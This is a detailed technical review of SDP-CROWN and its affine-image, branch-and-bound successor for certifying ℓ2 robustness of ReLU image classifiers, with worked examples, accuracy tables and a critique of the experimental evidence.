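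A ball also has the wrong shape for enclosing the image of a ball under a matrix, which is generally an ellipsoid. In an example from Chiu and colleagues, the matrix with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5) maps the unit disc to a tilted ellipse with half-axes of 1.62 and 0.62. The enclosing disc has 2.6 times the ellipse's area. Their appendix extends the theorem to ellipsoids whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. With the rule they propose for choosing the axes, the enclosing ellipse in this example has 1.6 times the area of the original. (The radius and half-axes printed in the paper's figure are too small to enclose the ellipse.) *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the enclosures can be too loose to prove much for networks trained without any limit on their norms.

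The paper's worked example, a small three-layer network, overstates SDP-CROWN's advantage over the linear pass. On a ball of radius 1 around (1, 1), the network computes −|x₁ − x₂|, whose minimum is −√2. SDP-CROWN returns exactly −√2, and the linear pass returns −2. But the linear pass takes its neuron bounds from interval arithmetic, which puts the second layer's inputs between −2 and 2. A backward pass over the ball puts them between −√2 and √2, and the linear pass then also returns −√2.

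### Nine networks trained to be smooth

Chiu and colleagues tested the method on the first 200 test images of MNIST or CIFAR-10, using one GPU with 32 GB of memory. The largest network, ConvLarge for CIFAR-10, has 2.47 million parameters. Its stated 65,000 neurons include the inputs and outputs, and about 62,500 are ReLUs.

The SDP-CROWN experiments use architectures from earlier papers, but every network was retrained to have a small Lipschitz constant. Each was trained from scratch to imitate the outputs of an ordinarily trained network, with a penalty on the spectral norms of its weights. The stated aim was to ensure that the networks had some ℓ2 robustness for the verifiers to prove.

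LipNaive, the simplest baseline, takes the margin at the unperturbed image and subtracts ρ times the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms, with the last matrix replaced by the row that computes the margin. β-CROWN had 300 seconds for branch-and-bound. The table shows average seconds per image in brackets.

| Network | Radius | Clean accuracy | PGD upper bound | SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | LipNaive |
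|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP | 1.0 | 79% | 54% | 32.5% (2.5) | 1.5% (1.2) | 36% (302) | 29% |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.3 | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.5% (12) | 0% (17) | 16% (257) | 77.5% |
| MNIST ConvLarge | 0.3 | 89.5% | 84% | 79.5% (88) | 0% (66) | 0% (307) | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A | 24/255 | 62% | 55.5% | 49% (12) | 7.5% (3.8) | 20% (201) | 39% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B | 24/255 | 66% | 59.5% | 49.5% (16) | 0% (8.7) | 3% (193) | 33% |
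| CIFAR-10 CNN-C | 24/255 | 51% | 47% | 42.5% (10) | 24.5% (5.8) | 35.5% (63) | 36.5% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 24/255 | 60.5% | 52.5% | 43.5% (9) | 6% (4.4) | 17.5% (146) | 33% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvDeep | 24/255 | 53% | 50.5% | 46% (25) | 22.5% (9.2) | 30.5% (133) | 39.5% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 8/255 | 74% | 72.5% | 63.5% (73) | 2.5% (47) | 5% (289) | 47.5% |

On the eight convolutional networks, SDP-CROWN verified between 7 and 79.5 percentage points more images than β-CROWN, without branching and in much less time. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, which used cuts from an integer solver that was given the ball constraint, verified at most 3.5 points more than β-CROWN on these networks.

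Solving the linear relaxation more carefully didn't help much either. LP-All computes every neuron's bounds with separate linear programs, then solves the triangle linear program with the ball as its input constraint. It verified 10% of images on the MNIST ConvSmall network, taking 0.6 hours per image, and 24.5% on CNN-C, the same as α-CROWN. The weakness therefore comes from relaxing the neurons one at a time.

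Much of SDP-CROWN's success comes from how the networks were trained. LipNaive takes at most about a second per network, and it beat β-CROWN on eight of the nine networks. SDP-CROWN builds its balls from the same spectral norms and beats LipNaive by 2.5 to 16.5 points, with the largest leads on CNN-B and the CIFAR-10 ConvLarge network.

The smoothness also reduces accuracy. The MNIST MLP classifies only 79% of the digits correctly, while an ordinary network of this size reaches about 98%. Verified accuracy counts only correctly classified images, so the retraining lowered the highest verified accuracy that any method in the table could reach.

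### Against full semidefinite solvers

Chiu and colleagues also ran two methods that solve semidefinite programs. LipSDP uses an SDP to compute a better Lipschitz constant than the product of norms. It does this once per network, either for the whole network or for two layers at a time, and could not be run on the larger networks. It gained at most two points over LipNaive, and SDP-CROWN verified more images on every network where both ran.

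The other method, BM-Full, comes from *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022). It restricts the SDP's matrix to low rank, which makes the problem non-convex but at least as tight as the usual SDP. Its computation grows with the cube of the number of neurons, and it could handle only the smallest network, the MNIST MLP with 200 ReLUs.

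| Method on the MNIST MLP | Verified accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 1.5% | 1.2 seconds per image |
| LP-All | 9% | 75 seconds per image |
| LipNaive | 29% | 0.02 seconds in total |
| LipSDP, whole network | 30.5% | 62 seconds in total |
| SDP-CROWN | 32.5% | 2.5 seconds per image |
| β-CROWN | 36% | 302 seconds per image |
| BICCOS | 38% | 198 seconds per image |
| GCP-CROWN | 41% | 173 seconds per image |
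| BM-Full | 53% | 0.3 hours per image |
| PGD upper bound | 54% | – |

On the MLP, BM-Full settled nearly every image, and SDP-CROWN verified 20.5 percentage points fewer. SDP-CROWN closed about 60% of the gap between α-CROWN and BM-Full in roughly 1/430 of BM-Full's time. The remaining gap is considerable, although Chiu and colleagues say that their bounds approach the tightness of full SDP methods. Part of it comes from the neuron bounds, because BM-Full used the tight ones from LP-All. The MLP is the only network on which they could compare SDP-CROWN with a full SDP method, and also the only one on which branching with linear bounds beat SDP-CROWN. β-CROWN's average time there is slightly above its time limit, which is hard to reconcile with its having verified a third of the images, so its times are only a rough guide.

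### A small r, and its conditions

SDP-CROWN takes 0.7 to 3.2 times as long as α-CROWN. This ratio is the break-even factor r, so the tighter bound has to save less than two levels of branching, compared with 16 to 20 for BaBSDP. SDP-CROWN uses the same matrix products as α-CROWN plus one short formula per layer, so a GPU can also bound many problems in one batch. These ratios are for single bounds with 300 ascent steps, and the 2025 experiments did not use SDP-CROWN inside a search tree.

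SDP-CROWN is this fast because it leaves out most of a full SDP. It captures how a layer's neurons depend on each other only through the length of their joint deviation from the centre. Its slopes come from a method that assumes a box. On a network with large spectral norms, the ball constrains the deeper layers only loosely.

SDP-CROWN also needs a region that resembles a ball. Enclosing the box in a ball worked well enough on the two-neuron network, because with two inputs the ball's radius is only √2 times the box's half-width. For a CIFAR-10 image and a half-width of 2/255, the enclosing ball has a radius of 0.43. The largest radius in the CIFAR-10 experiments was much smaller, 24/255 or about 0.09, and at that radius PGD already found adversarial examples for some of the correctly classified images on every network.

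## Affine-image SDP-CROWN with branch-and-bound

SDP-CROWN's enclosing balls grow with the spectral norms of the weight matrices, so the method needs networks trained to keep those norms small. Ordinary training produces much larger norms. For two MNIST networks with the same architecture, the product of the norms is 1.14 after smooth training and 1,132 after ordinary training. In 2026, Chiu and colleagues introduced affine-image SDP-CROWN, which adapts the method to ordinarily trained networks. They also ran it inside a branch-and-bound tree, which the 2025 experiments had not done.

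### Geometric loss and functional loss

At each ReLU layer, the backward pass replaces cᵀReLU(z) with a linear function gᵀz + h that lies below it on some set enclosing the possible neuron inputs z. This can loosen the bound in two ways. Geometric loss arises when the enclosing set contains inputs the network cannot produce. Functional loss arises when the linear function is not the best one for the enclosing set, so its minimum over the set is lower than that of cᵀReLU(z).

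α-CROWN encloses z in a box and has no functional loss. If a neuron has a positive coefficient, the lower line with α = 0 has the same minimum as the ReLU, and if the coefficient is negative, the upper line meets the ReLU at the end of the interval where the minimum occurs. All of α-CROWN's looseness at a single layer is therefore geometric.

SDP-CROWN has both kinds of loss. A weight matrix turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, which SDP-CROWN encloses in a ball or an axis-aligned ellipsoid. In the direction where the true ellipsoid is narrowest, the enclosure can be too wide by a factor of the rescaled weight matrix's condition number (its largest singular value divided by its smallest). The extreme case is a layer with more neurons than inputs, as first layers often have. In the three new CIFAR-10 networks, 3,072 inputs feed 4,096 neurons, so the possible values of z are flat in at least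 1,024 directions, but the enclosing ellipsoid has positive width in all of them.

The functional loss comes from the slope g, which SDP-CROWN takes from α-CROWN. Suppose z₁ and z₂ lie in a disc of radius 1 around (−½, −½), and the margin contains −y₁ − y₂, where yᵢ = ReLU(zᵢ). The minimum is −0.5, reached when one neuron's input is ½ and the other's is −½. Each input ranges from −1.5 to 0.5, so the upper lines have slope ¼, and α-CROWN's bound is −0.85. SDP-CROWN keeps that slope and improves the constant, which gives −0.73. With a slope of zero, the SDP-CROWN formula gives the exact minimum, −0.5.

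The new version therefore optimises g freely, together with the multipliers. A slope of zero would be poor in most deep networks, because a constant bound discards all the dependence between neurons that comes from earlier layers. The optimiser has to evaluate slopes by the final bound on the margin.

### Keeping the tilted ellipsoid

The new method reduces the geometric loss by requiring that z = Wx + b for some x in the previous layer's enclosing ellipsoid. The set of such z is an affine image of that ellipsoid, meaning the ellipsoid transformed by a matrix and a shift. In the first layer, where x is the network's input and ranges over a ball, the affine image is exactly the set of possible neuron inputs. In later layers, it is as accurate as the previous layer's ellipsoid.

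The simplest case shows how the constraint enters the bound. Let x lie in the unit ball around zero, let b = 0, and suppose every neuron has coefficient −1. The ReLU equals (z + |z|)/2, and for any λ > 0,

|z|/2 ≤ λz²/2 + 1/(8λ),

because the right side minus the left is half of a square. Using a separate λⱼ for each neuron and adding up gives

−Σyⱼ ≥ −½Σzⱼ − ½Σλⱼzⱼ² − Σ1/(8λⱼ).

The sum of squares equals xᵀMx, where M = Wᵀdiag(λ)W and diag(λ) is the diagonal matrix with entries λⱼ. For the bound to hold, σ must be at least xᵀMx for every x in the unit ball, which is true exactly when σI − M is positive semidefinite, where I is the identity matrix. The new constant is then −σ/2 − Σ1/(8λⱼ).

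Chiu and colleagues prove the general version from an SDP relaxation. For any coefficients c and slopes g, the constant is

h = −Στⱼqⱼ − ½[η + σ + Σ(φⱼ²/λⱼ − λⱼẑⱼ²)],

where

φⱼ = min{cⱼ − gⱼ − τⱼ(pⱼ − 1) − λⱼẑⱼ, gⱼ + τⱼpⱼ + λⱼẑⱼ, 0}.

Here ẑ is the centre of the affine image, pⱼz + qⱼ is the upper line of neuron j's triangle, and τⱼ is that line's multiplier. The multiplier η belongs to the axis-parallel ellipsoid, which the method keeps as an extra constraint. If that ellipsoid has half-axes eⱼ and the ellipsoid for x has half-axes dᵢ, the matrix becomes

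M = diag(d)Wᵀ[diag(λ) − η diag(e)⁻²]W diag(d).

The condition on σI − M is hard to enforce because M has one row per input of the layer. For the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network, M has 3,072 rows and 9.4 million entries. Enforcing the condition exactly while optimising the multipliers would mean solving a large semidefinite program, which SDP-CROWN was designed to avoid. The 2025 method in effect sets σ to the largest λⱼ times the squared spectral norm of W, with the columns of W scaled by d. This value is exact when all the λⱼ are equal but can be very loose when they differ.

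### The diagonal-dominance test on a 2×2 matrix

Affine-image SDP-CROWN uses a classical estimate, Gershgorin's theorem, with a scaling. For any positive numbers lᵢ, no eigenvalue of M exceeds the largest of the row values

γᵢ = Mᵢᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (lⱼ/lᵢ)|Mᵢⱼ|,

with negative values replaced by zero. The verifier sets σ to the largest γᵢ. The result is always safe, and gradient ascent can adjust the lᵢ along with the other parameters. The name "scaled diagonal dominance" refers to the condition this imposes on σI − M, whose diagonal entries must outweigh the scaled off-diagonal entries in the same row.

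Chiu and colleagues (2025) illustrated ellipsoids with the matrix whose rows are (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5). If λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, M has rows (2.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and its largest eigenvalue is 2.618. Without scaling, the row values are 2.5 + 0.5 = 3 and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so σ = 3. Setting l₂/l₁ to 0.236 changes the row values to 2.5 + 0.118 and 0.5 + 2.118. Both equal 2.618, so the row test now gives the largest eigenvalue exactly.

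The larger gain comes from giving the neurons different multipliers. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = ⅓, the off-diagonal entries cancel and M has rows (1, 0) and (0, ⅓). The test gives σ = 1, while the 2025 rule still gives 2.618. Since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, the bound is

−y₁ − y₂ ≥ −x₁ − ½ − ⅛ − ⅜ = −x₁ − 1,

which is at least −2 on the unit disc. The network attains −2 at x = (1, 0), so the bound is exact. The table compares it with the bounds from the other enclosures, all with the same slopes.

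| Set enclosing z₁ and z₂ | Lower bound on −y₁ − y₂ |
|---|---|
| Box | −2.14 |
| Disc | −2.14 |
| Axis-parallel ellipse | −2.04 |
| Affine image | −2.00 |
| True minimum | −2.00 |

With three or more inputs, the test can be loose even with the best scaling. If M has 1 on the diagonal and −½ everywhere else, its largest eigenvalue is 1.5, but no scaling brings the largest row value below 2. The multiplier η limits how loose the bound can get. If the verifier sets each λⱼ to η/eⱼ², M becomes zero and the formula reduces to the 2025 bound for the axis-parallel ellipsoid. A well-optimised affine-image bound is therefore never looser than SDP-CROWN's bound with the same ellipsoid and intervals.

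### Convolutions

The test takes little compute for convolutional layers because most entries of M are zero. The entry for two inputs can be nonzero only if some convolution window contains both of them. With a 4×4 window, a pixel can share a window only with pixels in the 7×7 square around it. For a colour image with 3,072 inputs, that square contains at most 147 of them. The GPU code lists the pairs within each window in parallel and adds up only those entries.

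Sparsity also makes the test tighter, because each row has fewer off-diagonal entries to add. The test is much looser for a fully connected layer. For 100 neurons with random ±1 weights on 100 inputs and all multipliers equal to 1, the row values average about 890, while the largest eigenvalue is about 400. For 1,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs, the figures are about 26,000 and 4,000. Scaling hardly helps, because all the rows are similar.

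On the five ordinary and adversarially trained networks, Chiu and colleagues tested the affine-image constraint only in the first layer, which is convolutional. They left it out for the smooth networks because the enclosing balls were already nearly tight. The gains on the smooth networks come mainly from the freed slopes. The constraint remains untested in deeper or fully connected layers.

### Inside the search tree

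Chiu and colleagues kept α,β-CROWN's branch-and-bound tree and replaced only the bound computed at each node. As in β-CROWN, splits add β multipliers and child nodes start from their parents' parameters.

The verifier keeps the scaling l and the multipliers that determine M at their root values throughout the tree, so it computes σ, the most computationally demanding part of the bound, only once. These values remain admissible at every node, so every bound in the tree is valid, and the bounds at later nodes still use semidefinite information from the root.

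Freezing the multipliers does loosen the bounds at the children. In the 2×2 example, split the first neuron and take the inactive case, where y₁ = 0 and z₁ ≤ 0. The true minimum of −y₂ is now −1.41. With the root's multipliers and β = ½, the bound is

−½z₂ + ½z₁ − ½ − ⅜ ≥ −1.58.

The term −½ is −σ/2, and the σ from the root still accounts for the first neuron's square, although that neuron no longer needs a relaxation. Recomputing σ for the second neuron alone would raise the bound to −1.50, the same bound β-CROWN gets from the triangle relaxation. Deep in the tree, where most of the important neurons have been split, frozen multipliers could give a looser bound than the ordinary linear one. Chiu and colleagues do not report how the results would change if the verifier updated the multipliers.

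### Verified accuracy

The tests cover the nine smooth networks from 2025 and five networks trained without norm limits. Of those five, the two called NOR had ordinary training and the other three had adversarial training. The tests ran on a machine with four RTX 4090 graphics cards, and every branch-and-bound method had 150 seconds per image. Each entry below gives the verified accuracy in per cent, with the average time in seconds in brackets where it matters for the comparison. The last two rows are smooth networks.

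| Network and ℓ2 radius | PGD upper bound | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN (2025) | New bound alone | New bound with branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-small NOR, 0.15 | 98 | 3 | 29.5 (109) | 30.5 | 42 | 69 (10) | 86.5 (27) |
| MNIST CNN-small ADV, 0.25 | 98.5 | 0 | 2.5 (147) | 3.5 | 33 | 90.5 (4.4) | 96.5 (7.0) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-small NOR, 8/255 | 75.5 | 5 | 24 (105) | 25 | 34.5 | 51.5 (21) | 61.5 (40) |
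| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 63.5 | 0.5 | 12.5 (122) | 13.5 | 9 | 39.5 (25) | 49 (49) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 53 | 0.5 | 12.5 (118) | 13.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 (21) | 42 (43) |
| MNIST MLP, 1.0 | 50.5 | 1.5 | 39 (49) | 40.5 | 32.5 | 44 (2.1) | 49.5 (8.4) |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, 8/255 | 72.5 | 2.5 | 6 (139) | 6 | 63.5 | 66.5 (7.7) | 70.5 (14) |

On all 14 networks, the new bound without branching verified more images than β-CROWN or BICCOS did with branching. LipNaive, the product-of-norms baseline, verified no images on the five networks with large norms.

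On CNN-A-Adv, β-CROWN fell 51 points short of the PGD upper bound here, but only six points short in the 2021 comparison with SDP-FO, where the region was an ℓ∞ box. The networks appear to be the same, so the shape of the region probably explains much of the difference. The radius also affects how hard the problem is.

The MNIST results weaken the objection that SDP-CROWN needs networks whose training has reduced their accuracy. CNN-small ADV, which has the same architecture as the smooth ConvSmall network, classifies 98.5% of the digits correctly and has a verified accuracy of 96.5% at radius 0.25. ConvSmall's verified accuracy cannot reach that level at any radius, because the network classifies only 87.5% of the digits correctly.

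On the MLP, the new PGD upper bound of 50.5% casts doubt on an older result. Chiu and colleagues reported in 2025 that BM-Full, the low-rank semidefinite method, verified 53% of the images. α-CROWN, SDP-CROWN and LipNaive have identical scores in both papers, so the network and images are presumably the same. If so, either some of BM-Full's proofs are false or the PGD bound is wrong. If the PGD bound is right, SDP-CROWN's 2025 result was closer to the best possible than it seemed.

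### The bound's share and the tree's share

The table reports linear and semidefinite bounds, each with and without branching, so the two effects can be separated. On CNN-A-Adv, α-CROWN alone verified 0.5%, and adding branching (β-CROWN) raised this to 12.5%. The new semidefinite bound verified 39.5% without branching and 49% with it.

On CNN-small ADV, the new bound raised verified accuracy from 0% to 90.5%, and branching added 6 points. On the MLP, where linear branching works well, branching alone added 37.5 points and the new bound alone added 42.5. Together they added only 48 points, because the two methods mostly verified the same images.

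On CNN-A-Adv, the new bound verified 30.5 points more than the 2025 version of SDP-CROWN, and branching added another 9.5. Of the five networks without a limit on their norms, the MNIST NOR network gained the most from branching, at 17.5 points.

To find out which changes to the bound mattered, Chiu and colleagues averaged lower bounds over 20 images and all nine rival classes. On the networks with large norms, freeing the slopes tightened SDP-CROWN's bounds, adding the affine image with every lᵢ fixed at 1 tightened them further, and optimising the scaling gave the best bounds. The advantage grew with the radius. On the smooth networks, these variants gave almost the same bounds.

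### Time per bound and per extra image

At the root, the new bound took between 1.8 and 10 times as long as α-CROWN on the five networks with large norms. A factor of 10 corresponds to a little over three levels of branching. The factor should be smaller below the root, because σ is already known. The preprint gives neither node counts nor time per node, so the break-even condition cannot be checked directly. The totals still favour the new bound, since on CNN-A-Adv it verified more than three times as many images as β-CROWN in a fifth of the average time.

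The totals also give an estimate of how long branching took per additional verified image. On the smooth MNIST ConvLarge network, β-CROWN verified nothing and averaged exactly 150 seconds, even though a tenth of the images are misclassified and need no proof. The averages therefore probably cover only images that survived the attack. On CNN-A-Adv that would be 127 images if the sample was 200, as the half-point steps in the results suggest. On these assumptions, branching took about 3,100 extra seconds and verified 19 more images, or roughly 160 seconds for each. BaBSDP took about two hours per additional image on the 5 × 100 network, although the region was a box and the hardware was different.

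Some images remain undecided on the harder networks. On CNN-A-Adv, 14.5% had neither a proof nor a known adversarial example after 150 seconds, and on CIFAR-10 CNN-small NOR the share was 14%. The frozen multipliers and the looser enclosures after the first layer could both contribute to this.

### Limits of the evidence

Chiu and colleagues ran all their experiments on ℓ2 balls, but an appendix extends the theorem to other norms, including the ℓ∞ box. The extension changes how the row values γᵢ combine into σ, which is the largest γᵢ for a ball and their sum for a box. On the two-neuron network with margin 2.6 − y₁ − y₂, equal multipliers λ make M equal to 2λI, so the sum is 4λ. The constant −2λ − 1/(4λ) is largest at λ ≈ 0.35, where it equals −√2 and the margin is at least 0.19. This matches the full SDP bound without first enclosing the box in a ball. Because the extension was not tested,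 its value is unknown on image networks and on the box-shaped regions that dominate the verification competition.

The five networks with large norms are small, with 4,804 ReLUs in the MNIST ones and 6,244 in the CIFAR-10 ones. The largest smooth network has about 62,500 ReLUs, but the verifier did not use the affine image on it. The method supports only ReLU activations.

Huan Zhang, one of the four authors, leads the α,β-CROWN project, so a badly configured β-CROWN baseline is less likely. But the same group developed most of the methods in the comparison, and nobody else appears to have tested the new one yet. The comparison leaves out two relevant linear methods, GCP-CROWN and clipping. Chiu and colleagues excluded GCP-CROWN because its cuts do not suit ℓ2 regions, although in 2025 it did better on the MLP than either BICCOS or β-CROWN. Slides for the α,β-CROWN Team's *Clip and Verify*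 present clipping for an input box, but the linear constraints it reuses are also valid on a ball.

These omissions could matter on the MLP, where linear methods were already within about ten percentage points of the upper bound. They are unlikely to reverse the result on CNN-small ADV, where the new bound verified 90.5% of the images in about four seconds each, while the best linear method verified 3.5%.
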